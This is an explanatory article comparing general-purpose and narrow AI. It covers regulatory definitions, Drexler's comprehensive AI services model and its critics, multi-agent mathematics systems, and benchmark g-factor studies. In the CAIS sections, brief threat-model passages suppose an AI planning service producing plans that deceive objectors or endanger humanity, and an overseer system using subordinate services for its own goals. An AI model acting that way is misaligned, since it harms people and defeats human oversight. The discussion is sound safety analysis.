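# General-purpose AI and narrow AI tools: whether general systems will arise, and which risks are theirs alone

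## What separates a general-purpose system from a narrow tool

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns how to do a task from data or experience, whereas an ordinary program follows steps that somebody wrote out. Narrow AI systems do one job. For example, a bank's loan-scoring model only estimates whether an applicant will repay. General-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, do many jobs, including translating letters, writing software, explaining contracts and analysing images.

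Some people expect AI to remain a collection of specialised tools, and expect developers to build general systems only when they have an unusual reason to. Others think that ordinary engineering and business now produce general systems, and that these carry risks narrow tools do not have. Much of this disagreement comes from the word "general", which can refer to how many things a system does, how well it does them, or how independently it acts.

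### How each kind is made

Almost all current AI, narrow or general, is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on an example, scores the output, slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) traces the difference between narrow and general AI to what the score rewards.

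Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) describe how narrow tools are built in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The builder starts with a task and a set of examples that pair each input with the right answer, such as a bank's past loan applications labelled by whether the borrower repaid. Training on these examples, which is called supervised learning, produces a model that does only one thing, which is to forecast repayment from an application. Testing is fairly simple, because the builder can hold back some of the labelled examples and count how often the model gets them right. Another evaluator with the same data should get the same figures. If the bank then wants a model that detects forged signatures, it will usually build one from scratch.

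A general-purpose model starts without a specific job. Its developers collect enormous amounts of text, images or sound. For text, they typically hide words and train the model to fill them in. This is called self-supervision because the hidden words serve as the right answers, so nobody has to label the data. Wang and colleagues grant that filling in words is also a task, but what matters to them is the internal representation of the material that the model forms in the process, which it can use for jobs nobody trained it to do. Aguirre's explanation is that the text contains the results of many kinds of work, so a model has to learn something of each to predict the text well.

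The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides development into stages. Gap-filling belongs to the first stage, pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Post-training then refines that model. One method is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. Another rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm. Developers then combine the model with other software to make a system that people can use. In these terms, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Many researchers call a large model that others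 adapt in this way a "foundation model".

A company can fine-tune an existing general model into a product that only reads X-rays, without knowing how the model's makers built it. Wang and colleagues still class the result as general-purpose, because the model's broad internal representation remains. A market full of specialised AI products is therefore weak evidence that the models behind them are specialised.

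### Where the line falls

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks and are not specialised for one function or domain. The EU's AI Act, in the text that entered into force in August 2024, has a similar definition. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose model must show significant generality, be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and fit into many kinds of later product. The definition mentions large-scale self-supervision as a typical case but does not require it. A model therefore qualifies under the Act because of what it can do, whereas Wang and colleagues classify models mainly by how they were built.

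Range and competence are hard to measure, so regulators use a proxy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That much computation is typical for a model with one billion parameters. A smaller model may still qualify if it does many things competently. A model above the threshold may not qualify if it does only one thing, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as examples.

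In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's research service, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring generality directly. They began with 14 cognitive abilities and cut the list to four domains, including attention and search, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Combining the four scores into one is difficult because the choice of formula determines how heavily one weak domain counts against a model that is strong elsewhere. For a model that scores 5, 5, 5 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 4, the geometric mean about 3.3 and the harmonic mean 2.5. Burden and colleagues compare the formulas without prescribing one. They also leave open the pass mark, which any yes-or-no definition needs because generality comes in degrees.

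### Breadth, skill and autonomy

Aguirre separates three properties: generality (the breadth of tasks a system can handle), intelligence (its skill at them), and autonomy (how far it acts without a person).

Systems differ in autonomy. Some only supply information or a plan and leave every action to the user; these are commonly called tool AI. Agents are at the other end of the scale. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, describes an agent as an AI that plans towards goals, adapts over many uncertain steps, and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. EU law does not define an agent, but the European Commission treats one as an AI system that will typically contain a general-purpose model. Tool AI is limited in autonomy, whereas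 a narrow tool is limited in breadth, so a chatbot that only answers questions is tool AI but is not narrow.

| System | Breadth | Skill | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Far above the best human players | Chooses its own moves, but only on the board |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins | One scientific domain | Very high within it | None; it returns a prediction |
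| Chatbot that only answers | Very wide | Expert in many subjects, weak at some simple tasks | Low; the user takes every action |
| Coding agent, such as Claude Code | Wide in the underlying model, mostly software in the product | High in software | High; it edits files and runs programs over many steps |

A system's skill at one task doesn't show how many other tasks it can do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is clearly not good at chess compared with the best computers. But the program that beats him does nothing except play chess.

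Aguirre lists AlphaFold as narrow, but Bengio and colleagues count a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt models of this type to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped proteins. The two sources disagree about how different two tasks must be to count as distinct. The narrow label seems to fit better in a discussion of risk, because everything AlphaFold does concerns molecules.

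A chatbot and a coding agent may well run on the same model. Much of the difference between them comes from scaffolding, added software that lets a model plan ahead, pursue a goal and use other programs. This is a good reason to distinguish autonomy from breadth, because a developer can add a good deal of autonomy to a model that is already broad.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) rejects the label "general purpose" as misleading marketing. It argues that a language model will return something for any prompt, but that the result is often useless or false, and that recognizing this takes knowledge of the context. This is a complaint about skill rather than breadth, since a system that does forty things, some of them badly, is still broader than one that scores loans. The complaint has more force against the AI Act's word "competently", though less than it once had. Bengio and colleagues report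 that by early 2026 leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standard tests across a range of professional and scientific subjects, while still making mistakes on tasks like counting the objects in a picture.

### A lower bar than AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding idea. On most accounts, it would at least match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Song and colleagues use the term for AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, which they take to imply a high degree of autonomy. Aguirre sets a higher bar for "full" AGI, which must perform essentially every human cognitive task at or above the level of top experts, and remarks that no human has that kind of intelligence.

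A general-purpose system need not match people at every task or act on its own. In early 2025 Aguirre estimated that models such as the GPT series, Claude and Gemini were trained with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, a hundred to a thousand times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. A model far weaker than the leading ones can therefore legally count as general-purpose.

This matters because people often mistake doubts about AGI for doubts about general systems. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even humans are not general, because evolution tuned people for a limited set of tasks and they don't notice the tasks outside it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three. ChatGPT does many different jobs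 regardless of who is right in this dispute.

The properties may not be wholly separate. In the interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that generality could mean coping with many environments, learning a new task from a few demonstrations, or acting coherently over weeks and months. He suspected that all three depend on the same underlying ability. A system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but varied environments, scarce data and long projects all require it to make good use of limited experience. If so, making systems broader would tend to give them some of the ability that autonomy needs, even if nobody has yet turned them into agents.

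### The specialist view and the generalist view

The specialist view consists of three claims: practical demand is for specific tasks; people would therefore need a special motive to build a general system, either the wish to copy a human being or the wish to do harm; and so the risks peculiar to general systems are small compared with those of ordinary tools. Different people hold parts of this view, but no author named here defends all of it.

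The claim about demand has the most support. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that because resources are finite, a system that concentrates on fewer tasks can usually get better at them. They also argue that competition will eliminate models that are too costly or unreliable for the domains that matter. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that specialised models can be easier to verify. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, recommends a narrow tool wherever one would be enough and the agency has the means to build it.

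Some of this support is weaker than it looks. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to surpass people at anything important. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes combining many domain specialists, somewhat like K. Eric Drexler's earlier idea of AI as a set of bounded services, in the hope that together they will provide much of the usefulness of AGI. Both proposals are about how to achieve breadth, and both assume that people want it. The advice to public agencies warns against choosing general-purpose AI merely because it needs no bespoke development, which suggests that convenience already draws buyers to general models.

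The main argument for general systems is that buyers want specific jobs done, but together they want a great many, and an existing general model may need only instructions or some fine-tuning to do the next one. Aguirre adds that a company with a general system can enter every sector at once instead of choosing one. Ngo argues that training a single system end to end shapes all its parts to work together, and so should be more efficient than getting many separate systems to cooperate. These arguments don't establish whether the general model is cheaper or better for a given job.

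The specialist side offers little evidence for its claims about motive. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that several definitions of AGI amount to mimicking humans, which they think is far too limited a goal, but they do not say that general systems can arise only that way. Generalists answer that profit is a sufficient motive and that some generality is unplanned. Aguirre points out that developers trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and it acquired many capabilities they had neither predicted nor intended. Specialists can fairly respond that intention played a part, since Aguirre also says that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific goal of developing AGI. Still, wanting a machine that can do people's work is different from wanting to reproduce a person, and it involves no malice.

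The claim about risk does not follow from the other two, even if they are true. Something can be rare and still do great damage, and a single malicious release might be enough. The generalist's argument is also incomplete, because general systems could become common without adding to the harm that narrow tools already do. Bengio and colleagues group the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, but narrow tools can also cause some of the harms in those categories. Generalists point out that breadth changes how a system can surprise people. Aguirre notes that a chess program may make an unforeseen move but will only ever play chess, while a general system may do a kind of thing nobody expected. Aguirre expects the gravest danger from systems that are high in breadth, skill and autonomy together.

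Two questions therefore need separate answers: by which routes could general systems arise, and which harms depend on their generality?

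## The argument that specialised services make general agents unnecessary

The most developed case against building general agents is K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler accepted that AI could eventually do the full range of human tasks at a superhuman level, but he expected this to come from a large collection of bounded AI services, which people and software would combine as needed. He called this comprehensive AI services (CAIS). His argument only partly supports the specialist view, because he expected general capability and doubted only that anyone needs to put all of it into one agent.

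Drexler is arguing against the need for what he calls an AGI agent, a single autonomous system that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. AGI usually means a level of ability, which a system could reach without being an AGI agent. Some of Drexler's disputes with his critics stem from this difference.

### From single services to general capability

In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Such a system can still have broad knowledge. A superhuman translator would count as a service, even though good translation takes detailed knowledge of history, engineering and science.

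Drexler starts from the premise that people value AI systems for the tasks they can do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. People also care how well a system does the job and how much time, money and effort it takes to acquire. Military and economic competition reward the same things, and in Drexler's view neither requires an agent with open-ended, human-like ambitions.

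No single service needs every skill. Some abilities, such as applying physics or recognising unacceptable behaviour, will be useful in many services, and others in only a few. But nobody can list in advance all the services people will want, so a general agent would have an obvious advantage over a fixed collection of services whenever a new kind of job came up.

Drexler's solution is a service that develops other services. Developing an AI system involves working out what the client wants, designing and training the system, testing it, deploying it, and upgrading it in response to feedback. AI can take over these jobs one at a time. When no existing service can handle a request, the development service trains a new system or combines existing ones. Some of its products will be better tools for AI development, so progress can accelerate. Shah points out that no system in this loop has to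 rewrite itself, because research services produce better components that other research services then use.

If this works, Drexler thinks the two usual reasons for expecting AGI agents both fail. The first is that self-improving AI will almost unavoidably produce them. But a system that can improve AI must be good at AI development before it is good at, say, carrying out a plan to seize power. Its owners could use that skill for ordinary development straight away, and would have no compelling reason to put the process inside an opaque agent. The second is that an AGI agent would be uniquely valuable, but it is hard to see what it would add if services can already do any job on request.

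Drexler defines CAIS so that its "C" is effectively the "G" in AGI. The full collection of services includes one that coordinates the others and gives the user a seamless interface to them. He argues that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as infeasible or incoherent.

This makes part of the argument true by definition. If the services cover everything, no agent can cover more. The definition leaves open whether a collection of services would do each job as well as one agent, at a similar cost and speed, and which of the two will be built first. It also means a complete CAIS would be general-purpose, so Drexler's argument is no reason to expect general capability to stay rare.

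Drexler prefers services partly for safety, because developers can test components separately, limit the information each one receives, and have independent systems look for faults in one another's proposals. He also thinks optimising a system for a bounded task constrains it, since any effort spent off the task is waste. Shah compares this to how engineers tune a racing car for speed and a bus for passengers, instead of building one "generally capable vehicle" to replace both.

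Even so, Drexler thinks that AGI will probably come "unless actively prevented". Many people want to build it, some out of scientific curiosity, and strong development services would make it easier to build. The same services could help people who mean harm. But he expects AGI agents to arrive after the world already has very capable services for security, monitoring and the design of safer agents.

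The argument is weak on how much later general agents would arrive. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the pair access to the internet. Shah thought Drexler wouldn't call this an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal and people could still read its plans. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, took Drexler to be assuming that fairly responsible organisations would develop CAIS well before anyone else had equally powerful AI, and would restrict access to the strongest planning services. McCluskey found this plausible but considered it one of the weakest parts of the analysis. Dai's doubt looks well founded now that developers build coding agents in much the way he described, by adding scaffolding to an existing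 model.

### Finding a cancer treatment both ways

Suppose a hospital wants a drug for a tumour that resists existing ones. Under CAIS, people set the goal and split it into tasks with help from AI. One service searches the literature for proteins that the tumour depends on, and a system like AlphaFold predicts their shapes. Other services propose molecules that might bind to those proteins and estimate how toxic each is. If no service can predict how this tumour will become resistant, the development service trains one on patient records. Rival services look for flaws in the leading candidates, and doctors choose which to put into a trial. Each service stops once it has delivered its result.

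A single agent would receive only the final goal and work out the steps itself. It would move between reading, modelling and ordering laboratory tests, keep everything it learned in one place, and revise its plan if a trial failed. Nobody would have to specify the intermediate steps, which would save work but also remove natural opportunities to check them.

In a passage quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, McCluskey guessed that human review of the subtasks could delay a cancer cure by hours or by months. He hadn't thought of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling". A delay of a few months matters a great deal to a dying patient, and to a company whose competitor has a similar drug.

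Splitting up the work may also protect people less than it seems to. Dai imagined asking a planning service for a complete plan to cure cancer. The service could finish on time and within its budget and still return a plan that involved deceiving anyone who might object, or even human extinction, because those limits apply to the planning and not to the plan's contents. Shah replied that people can inspect a written plan more easily than the goals inside an agent, though he admitted that he couldn't really say why the problem seemed easier in this form. McCluskey thought that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software at all. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on whether people are willing to keep the assignments small and read the results.

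### Hanson on tools, innovation and firms

Hanson gives some reasons to expect AI to stay in many pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he argued that a few general tools are very useful, but that the many specific ones are worth more in total. He sees this in industry, education and companies' know-how. He expects intelligence to be similar, and thinks human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules, none of them fully general.

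He also argues that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that it rarely comes in a few large advances. The most cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of all citations, and the distribution is about the same in every field, including mathematics. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a lump, but not an unusual one by the standards of the previous 70 years of computing. If AI progress continues this way, a single insight is unlikely to suddenly give one team a general system far ahead of everyone else's.

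Hanson supports Drexler's claim about tasks with the history of firms. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few giants. Hanson reports that most scholars today don't think even unregulated firms would grow that large. Economists study the question as a firm's choice to make or buy what it needs. A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs tight coordination with its central decisions, or if it is hard to write a contract with an outside supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. By analogy, AI services should merge only where there is a strong reason to.

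The analogy supports specialised jobs better than it supports specialised workers. An accountant and a sales manager do different work, but they have much the same basic abilities, and either could retrain. A company of specialists gives specialised roles to people with general intelligence. AI could be organised the same way, with one general model used for every role.

Hanson's timing forecast has also held up poorly. In 2019 he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several, and thought experienced researchers all saw it as distant. Seven years later, AI systems are proving open conjectures in mathematics. He had said his view of intelligence could change if he saw big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Large language models may be such an innovation, although they too improved through a long series of smaller steps.

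### Objections to splitting the work

Richard Ngo objects to Drexler's model in *Comments on CAIS*, but grants that services may replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system is superhuman at nearly everything. For example, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. But Ngo argues that relying on services for long would be difficult, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

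Ngo gives his own essay as an example of a task that does not divide easily. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. This impression drew on conversations and background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. He accepts that an AGI might have modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify them, or at least understand how they fit together, when training might produce a better arrangement that nobody understands.

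Drexler replies that this approaches the problem backwards, because engineers usually build broad systems by combining components. People who picture a unified mind naturally ask how to divide it. A self-driving car with a conversational interface, for example, would contain components for vision, planning and speech, and nobody would build it by dividing up a general-purpose driver. This accounts well for cars, but it does not explain how combining components could produce Ngo's essay.

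Experiments with language models suggest that each of them is right about some tasks. Splitting works better for long tasks, because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, has only about a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without error. Short subtasks make it practical to check each result before continuing. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task with no errors by breaking it into single steps.

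The same paper also sets out the case for giving all the work to one agent. Tran and Kiela base it on the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that implies a summary can lose information about the original but cannot add any. For a fixed amount of reasoning, one agent should therefore use information more efficiently than several agents that pass summaries to each other. Tran and Kiela confirmed this with three families of models on questions that require several linked facts. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* used a bookkeeping task in which some steps depended on much earlier ones. It measured a single agent's performance as the task went on and the loss at each handover, and from these calculated how long the task had to be before a chain of agents, each doing five steps, should start to outperform a single agent.

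Teams also do worse when a task requires continual interaction with its surroundings. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that scores on fixed tests rise steadily as teams of agents grow, reaching 89% on a set of programming problems with five agents. In sustained interactive work, the effort of coordination and the spread of errors between agents outweigh these gains. The hospital's drug search involves both kinds of work, so a mixed arrangement might well be best.

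Ngo's second argument is about efficiency. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, putting those faculties in one system would probably take fewer resources, especially if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Drexler told Shah by email that the supposed advantage of unified agents comes from an "illusion of simplicity". He argued that a single agent would still need all the functions of a set of services, plus some way of coordinating them, and that putting them in an opaque box only hides the complexity.

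That is a fair warning against assuming that a general agent would be simple to design, but the argument is less convincing now that developers can train one large model and get many of those functions without designing each separately. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can approximate the performance of a multi-agent system while using much less text and time. Once the library grows past a certain size, the agent gets worse at choosing the right skill, particularly when several are similar, though sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps. So some division is still useful, but it can be among instructions given to the same model.

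Ngo also worries about the overseer that combines the services. It would need a broad understanding of the world to handle unfamiliar jobs, and it might need training over very long periods to carry out complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services too, which again raises the question of how well such services compete with a unified system.

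Drexler's later answer, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), is to organise AI as people organise large projects. Competing models propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from other AI systems. Specialised systems then carry out tasks with fixed budgets and authority, while others monitor the results. No single system controls the whole, just as no single person controlled the building of a spacecraft. This answers the worry as long as people really make the choices. Ngo expected people to be removed for the sake of efficiency, because there is no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that a merged system with an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value, would be dangerous, and thought this threat more relevant than others.

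Shah's main objection is historical, and it supports Ngo's case for training a single system end to end. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training has beaten systems that engineers designed part by part. Shah therefore expects services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but expects a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody can build one.

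Hanson replies that Shah and Ngo both neglect what is known about firms and software. People have repeatedly overestimated how easy it is to make huge firms, and beginners overestimate how easy it is to write large programs without much internal structure. He says the best machine-learning systems already have a lot of structure and much larger ones will need more. McCluskey is less sure that experience with ordinary software applies, because modularity seems to matter less in machine learning. Shah's examples are more relevant, but they are individual capabilities such as vision, so they don't show that training a whole drug-development programme end to end would be worthwhile.

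Some arrangements fall between the two. One commenter on Shah's summary described a language model that serves a translator, a keyboard corrector and several text classifiers, and improves by learning from all their errors. Shah broadly agreed that this was possible, and saw the main drawback as opacity. The services would still do separate jobs, but people would find it harder to interpret what passed between them.

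### How the forecast has fared

In January 2026 Drexler wrote that developments fit his model. He said that systems with many components had become dominant and orchestration central, and that "agentic" software was mostly organising task-focused work. He described AI as a pool of resources that people can put to thousands of uses. There is good evidence for this, much of it from mathematics, but it supports some parts of the 2019 forecast much better than others.

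The clearest example is from December 2026, when Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. A whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this rule can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields, and the class group measures how badly it fails. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the proof shows that one part of the class group, the 5-torsion subgroup, has an average size of exactly 2 for imaginary quadratic fields, as Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in the 1980s. A multi-agent system called Cogentic found the proof, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

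*谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how Cogentic works. A scheduler divides the problem into several lines of attack, which separate prover agents explore in parallel. The scheduler may not guess at the answer or favour an approach. Some reviewer agents check each draft for errors, while others compare drafts to find mistakes that the provers share. Reviewers treat every step as wrong until a prover has rigorously justified it. If they reject a draft, the system can still save any sound intermediate result in a permanent ledger, which also records dead ends.

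This is close to the competing proposals and independent critics that Drexler recommended in 2019, and the ledger is one way to reduce the information lost when agents hand over work. People still had a role. After Cogentic showed that the average was bounded, the research team steered it towards finding the exact value. Pagano later studied the finished proof, drew a more general method from it, and gave the method to the agents, which used it to get further results.

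But every agent ran on the same internal version of Gemini 4, so one general model did the specialised jobs of scheduler, prover and reviewer. That supports Ngo's point about shared faculties. The model's breadth may also have helped with the mathematics, since the proof used ergodic theory, a different field, to show that the remaining error terms vanish. Drexler left some room for this outcome in 2019, when he wrote that his differentiated systems were "not necessarily narrow". But he also described a research community that was building relatively narrow systems and composing them into broader ones, and Cogentic was not built that way.

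Other results also show that organising a model's work can improve its performance. AI Beat (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% on a hard mathematics benchmark by itself, while DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which organises the model into parallel workstreams with reviewers, scored 48%. Some of the gain may come from using more computation on each problem. Google (2026) says that teams of agents using Gemini 3.7 Flash solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture. Both results are successes for orchestration, but the model being orchestrated is again a general one.

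The evidence on specialised components is less favourable to Drexler. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus combines a general model with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its fullest version also uses AlphaProof, a specialised system trained on olympiad mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the full version solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted. The researchers then found that the simplest version, which used only the general model and Lean's error messages, could prove all nine too, though at greater cost on the hardest. They describe a shift "from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops". The specialised parts still help on difficult problems, but they matter less as the general model improves.

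Orchestration is also changing. *Numina Fuse* (2026) describes a system that turns ordinary mathematics into Lean, whose developers began with a prescribed sequence of steps and moved during 2026 to an orchestrator that decides which agents to use. The parts that lasted were the project record, the Lean tools and the verification, none of which depended on a particular model. The lasting value of outside checks counts in Drexler's favour, but the move away from a fixed sequence is what Ngo would have expected, since it leaves more of the division of labour to the AI.

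Mathematics suits this way of working unusually well, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. A drug search has no such check, and it may take an expensive trial to show that a plausible intermediate result is wrong. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that organised teams of agents can do very difficult work, but weaker evidence that they would beat a single agent at running a company or developing a medicine. The results also don't settle Drexler's prediction about AGI agents, because Cogentic worked on problems that people had set, and DeepMind did not need to give it open-ended goals to get the proof.

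## How training on broad data produces general ability, and how general today's models are

The Gemini model behind Cogentic, like other large language models, got its breadth by learning from material covering almost every field, not by combining narrower services as Drexler had expected. That explains how one system can do many jobs. It is harder to say how far those jobs draw on a shared ability, and where the gaps are.

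### Why predicting text teaches many skills

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point it gives each possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. Take this sentence:

"Marta set out for the capital of Portugal with 50 euros, spent 32 on the journey and arrived in Lisbon with 18, but she told her anxious mother that she had plenty left."

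A model needs some geography to predict "Lisbon" and has to subtract to predict "18". "Plenty" is hard to predict as a description of 18 euros unless the model can infer that Marta doesn't want her mother to worry. Nobody tells the model to learn geography, arithmetic or psychology, but each makes some of the words easier to predict.

The usual penalty for a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model that treats every whole number from 1 to 100 as equally likely to come next gives "18" a probability of 0.01, for a penalty of 4.6. A model that can subtract might give it 0.9, for a penalty of 0.1. Memorising the sentence would also lower the penalty, but only for that sentence, whereas subtraction also helps with bank statements, recipes and physics homework. A model has too few weights to memorise all its training text. Training therefore tends to produce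 internal representations that serve many kinds of text, although a model may learn only a shallow pattern where that predicts well enough.

Transfer occurs when training on one task improves performance on another. Builders of narrow tools could use it too, but Wang and colleagues observe that starting from scratch is usually simpler. In language models, the gains from transfer were large enough to change the field. The research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that training on fairly uncurated web text let general models overtake specialised ones at many language tasks.

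Once a model has this ability, the prompt determines which task it does. If a prompt lists three French words, each followed by its English equivalent, and then a fourth French word, the most likely continuation is its English translation. The examples make that continuation more probable without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning on instructions and good responses lets people ask for a translation without giving examples.

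Reinforcement learning then adds problem-solving skills. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. The model may learn to break up a problem, check a result or abandon an approach that isn't working, and these skills could be useful in other tasks.

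It is less certain how much these habits transfer. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, argued that the gains from longer reasoning had so far been limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where answers are clear. Epoch AI notes that developers are spending heavily on training environments for particular industries. Poor transfer would explain this spending, but developers might do the same if transfer were excellent.

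The training rewards accurate predictions and correct answers, and nobody had to try to copy a mind at any stage. The model still learns a great deal about how people think and write, because people wrote most of the text.

### What benchmark scores have in common

If broad training produces a shared ability, models that do better at one task should tend to do better at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain it. Researchers now apply his method to AI models, using benchmarks as the tests.

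Researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, then find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. After rescaling, each benchmark contributes one unit of variation, for a total of five. The weighted sum, called the first component, accounted for 4.5 of these units, or 90%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would account for only about 20% in a large sample.

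The largest of these studies, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), started with 3,862 models from a public repository and kept 591 after removing those that were too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a smaller but newer set. An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), found three factors, while the others found one dominant factor.

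| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Tasks from the HELM collection | 33%, 31% and 17% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

The pattern also appears outside English. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component explained 75% of the variation in models' scores across eight tasks in Danish. A general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variation in people's test scores.

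The disagreement over the number of factors is smaller than it looks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell's comprehension factor correlates at 0.51 with the reasoning factor and at 0.43 with language modelling, so the three overlap. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict partly to the choice of tests, since a set that leaves out some abilities can't show how those abilities relate to the rest.

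A more serious worry is that newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so benchmark scores would correlate even if developers had improved each skill separately. Krakauer checked this by predicting every score from the model's release date and analysing the variation that remained. The first component still explained 77% of it, so a model that does better than its release date predicts in one subject tends to do so in others too. Ilić and Gignac's sample also suggests that release date doesn't fully explain the correlations, because most of their models were quite close in age. Those models differed more in size, and the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, though the benefit of extra size shrank as models got larger.

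A common factor describes differences between models and doesn't measure how good any of them are. The models Ilić and Gignac tested averaged just 18% on a set of school arithmetic problems, yet the general factor was strong. The factor also covers only the abilities tested. None of the 12 tests involved spatial ability, and the researchers accept that this may have inflated the result. They called the factor "artificial general ability", partly because the scores might reflect what the models had learned rather than intelligence in the stricter sense.

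We also can't determine the factor's cause from benchmark scores, because they would look much the same under two explanations that Epoch AI describes. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers work on each one.

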